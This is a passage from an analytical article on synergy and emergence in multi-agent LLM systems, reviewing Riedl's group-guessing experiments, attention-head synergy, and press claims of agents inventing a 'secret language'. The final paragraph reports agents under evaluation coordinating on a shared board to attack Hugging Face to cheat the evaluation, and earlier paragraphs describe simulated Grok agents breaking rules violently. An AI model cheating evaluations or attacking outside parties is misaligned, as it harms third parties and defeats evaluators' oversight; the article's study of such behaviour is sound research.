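For 600 groups, F would average 1,200 by chance alone, with a standard deviation of 49. If every group had a p-value of exactly 0.2, F would be about 1,931, nearly 15 standard deviations above the chance average, even though no single group would be significant. Weak evidence from many groups can therefore add up to strong evidence overall, so the two results don't contradict each other.

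A pooled p of 10⁻¹⁶ and only 21 groups below 0.05 are still an odd combination. If a small effect moved all the groups in the same direction, and their scores were normally distributed, an effect large enough to produce that pooled p would put about 10% of the groups, or 60, below 0.05.

Short games may explain part of the shortage. A game that ends after six rounds has three blocks of two, which can be arranged in only six orders, so its score can never rank in the top 5% of distinct orders. But short games wouldn't explain why the pooled result is so strong. One possible cause is how the analysis handled groups that scored higher than every shuffle. With 200 shuffles, a careless calculation gives such a group a p-value of zero, whose logarithm is infinite. If software replaced zero with 10⁻¹⁶, seven such groups could produce the overall result even if the other 593 showed nothing. The usual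 fix is to count the real data as one of the shuffles, so that p can't fall below 1/201. Riedl published his code, and a plot of the 600 p-values would show whether the evidence comes from many groups or a handful.

His other results show that the share of significant groups is not very informative. With three categories of guess instead of two, 5.8% of groups were significant and the pooled p was again below 10⁻¹⁶. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 3.3%, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but the pooled p was 1. In most of the Llama groups, the agents swung together between too high and too low, and this kind of redundancy lowers the score.

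Riedl also has evidence that doesn't depend on pooling p-values. He subtracted the median shuffled score from each group's real score and tested whether the differences tended to be positive. They did in all three conditions, though the evidence was strongest with the plain prompt and weakest with the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.02). After he removed steady trends over time, the median difference was 0.07.

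A positive difference means only that a group scored above its own shuffles. The largest corrected score was 4.88, but the original score can't exceed 1 bit when V has two categories, so that group's shuffled score must have been far below zero. A group that scores −1 when its shuffles score −3 gets a corrected score of +2, even though its whole is still less than the sum of its parts. The result is evidence of some structure over time, but it doesn't establish that the groups were more than the sum of their parts.

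In the emergence-capacity test, about 32% of groups had individually significant results, more than six times the chance rate, so the same puzzle does not arise. The test's weakness, as described above, is that agents with habits of their own may look synergistic without interacting.

### What "think about others" changed

The theory-of-mind prompt had its clearest effect on alignment. Riedl measured how much information the current guesses of three agents together give about the group's next error. The corrected value was close to zero with the plain and persona prompts but clearly positive with the theory-of-mind prompt (p ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But the three guesses together gave hardly more information than the best two of them. Riedl concludes that the agents had settled on a shared approach, which made the group stable but "informationally redundant".

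The agents also took on more distinct roles. A statistical comparison found that members differed consistently, for example in tending to guess low, in more groups with personas than without, and in still more with the theory-of-mind prompt. But that prompt told agents to consider what roles others might be playing and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so the roles are a poor example of emergence if emergence means behaviour that nobody asked for.

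Whether the theory-of-mind prompt increased synergy depends on the null model. The main emergence-capacity test was significant for 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups, but only 18% of theory-of-mind groups. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories and removed steady trends, the plain and persona conditions showed synergy and the theory-of-mind condition did not (p = 0.991). When he compared the same data with a simulated agent that mechanically halves the range, only the theory-of-mind condition passed (p = 0.025). He considers this the stricter baseline, with some reason, because it removes what agents would do by following the feedback independently. But the result reverses with the baseline, so it needs a second experiment before anyone builds on it.

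Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy, on the scale of the analysis, was associated with a 27% larger effect of synergy on the odds of success. This fits the game, since agents have to pursue the same total while making different guesses.

Groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop patterns, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy only in the first ten rounds, and gave extra weight to some groups to compensate for the 23% that had finished by then. However, synergy was not randomly assigned to groups, and a p-value of 0.014 is modest for one of several related tests. A separate analysis of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

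Thinking about other players could also leave agents stuck. Agents running Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops when the feedback seemed contradictory, for instance when 8 was too low and 9 too high. Some noted that the other players might have changed their guesses, but couldn't decide how to respond. To work around this, Riedl added a line to the prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

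### A synergistic core inside language models

The parts in a decomposition can also be components of a single model. Riedl and Rosas describe work from January 2026 in which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated a model's attention heads as the parts. For every token, they recorded the size of each head's output, then calculated the synergy and redundancy between pairs of heads over time. Pairs in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in several model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and when the parts were "experts", the sub-networks that some models switch between.

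This synergistic core was absent from networks with random starting weights, so training must produce it. Comparing checkpoints would show when it forms and whether ability changes at the same time.

Switching off synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than switching off redundant ones. Some of the difference is expected, because other heads carry the same information as a redundant head. The heads' position could also contribute, since removing middle layers might do more damage whatever they contain. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the two explanations. Reinforcement learning also brought larger gains when it adjusted the synergistic regions, but fine-tuning on examples did not. This difference between training methods would not be expected if the model's abilities were simply located in the synergistic core.

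The method also ignores the content of a head's output, because it measures only the size, and it can't detect synergy that needs three heads, because it examines only pairs. For example, if Y is 1 when an odd number of three coin flips are 1, knowing any two of the flips doesn't help predict Y.

### An exclusive-or gate passes the test

An exclusive-or gate takes only a handful of transistors but has one bit of synergy, so synergy can't be sufficient for emergence in any sense relevant to studying planning or self-monitoring. Riedl and Rosas mostly word their criterion as a necessary condition ("only if"), and the gate is no counterexample to that. But elsewhere they treat any positive synergy as enough to meet the criterion, and by that standard the gate counts as emergent.

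Riedl and Rosas also apply their definition to people who work with an AI system. In a study by Riedl and Weidmann, users improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that this would be synergy even if the AI merely drew out what the users already knew, because the knowledge showed up only when the two worked together. That follows from their definition, but it also means that a prompt creates emergence when it elicits a hidden ability. Researchers who fine-tune a smaller model as a baseline are trying to rule out such cases.

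Riedl describes synergy as a structural property of parts and wholes, not as evidence of sophisticated thinking or consciousness. He notes that it also arises in simple systems, such as models of how behaviour spreads through a network. Finding synergy among ten agents therefore does not show whether any of them can represent what the others believe.

The answer also depends on what the researcher counts as a part and as an outcome, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge. Suppose a group of agents develops a code. If the parts are the agents and the outcome is the next word the group will use, the code is redundancy, because every agent knows the same words. If the parts are a message and the group's shared history, and the outcome is the message's meaning, the code may be almost pure synergy, because an outsider who has only the message or only the history learns nothing about the meaning. Both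 descriptions are correct, so a claim about synergy has to state the parts, the outcome and the time delay.

One advantage of the criterion over definitions based on a jump is that it can be tested on a single system at a single size, without a series of larger and smaller models. If a well-powered analysis finds only redundancy among ten agents, that casts serious doubt on the claim that they form more than a collection.

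### Emergence World and the "secret language"

In September 2026, newspapers reported a more dramatic claim, that groups of agents had invented their own language. The company Emergence AI had let the agents interact in simulated towns. Several reports covered the result, including Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, wrote that eight models had taken part for 16 days, and that up to half of all messages in some worlds were indecipherable.

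*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes agents that invented shared expressions without being told to or rewarded for it. In one world, they called independent reviewers "cold hands". In another, they used "the ledger remembers" to mean that earlier behaviour could be held against an agent. But the study did not show that the agents had created an entirely new language or were hiding anything on purpose. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything.

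Baronchelli points out that each of the eight worlds ran only once, so it is unclear how reliably such expressions arise. If half the messages are obscure in one world and few are in another, a second run of each might reverse which world has more.

The figure of one half also needs a comparison, because the same readers might fail to understand many messages between human engineers, or many that the agents wrote on the first day. Agents that run on the same model may also come up with the same phrase independently, because they share their training. Running ten copies in isolation would show how many "shared" expressions appear without contact. If expressions spread from one agent to another, agents should start using them after seeing them, and shuffling the record of who received which message should remove that pattern.

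The company's first season had more runs, but it covered behaviour in general rather than language. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five worlds of ten agents that ran for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world, all ten agents survived and none committed a crime. In the Grok 4.1 Fast world, violence and arson were frequent and every agent was dead within four days.

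Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the general outcome stayed the same. However, their figures come from one representative run per world, so readers can't tell how much the numbers varied between runs. They make no statistical claims about the models.

The single-model worlds serve as baselines for the mixed one. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the surrounding agents restrained them. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the mixed world also lasted longer, and Grok agents filled only some of its ten roles. The evidence that good behaviour can erode is much weaker, since Claude agents went from no violations in their own world to three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one.

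The logs from this season are public, which allowed outsiders to check how the world worked. *Emergence World* describes the Grok world as a collapse amid extreme violence, but according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the agents appear to have died from running out of energy, not from crime. Crime also gave the criminal nothing of value, and reporting it had no effect. Some of what looks like a model's character may therefore reflect the simulation's rules.

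The program that runs the simulation is not public. *Guardrails Between Agents* uses a smaller version, built for the paper from the released prompts and logs. A request for the original, made in October 2026, had received no reply by the time the work was finished. The smaller version was adjusted until it reproduced the Grok results, so the match is not independent confirmation, and the paper says the original might behave differently.

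Controlled experiments give better support to the idea behind the headlines. City St George's' *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* describes a 2025 study in which groups of agents agreed on shared conventions, a result that held for four different models. Baronchelli, who took part in the study, adds that the agents interacted locally, with no leader and no view of the whole population. The groups could develop a collective bias that agents did not show when tested alone, so the bias is new relative to a baseline of individual agents. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for further experiments on how communication between agents evolves.

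Conventions have also appeared where nobody was studying them. Baronchelli recounts an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into agents that found a shared message board while OpenAI was evaluating them. The agents developed rules for identifying themselves and managing shared resources, and words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" began to affect what they did. Some of the agents used the board to organise an attack on the company Hugging Face, hoping to cheat on an evaluation. The conventions helped them carry out the attack but did not cause it.
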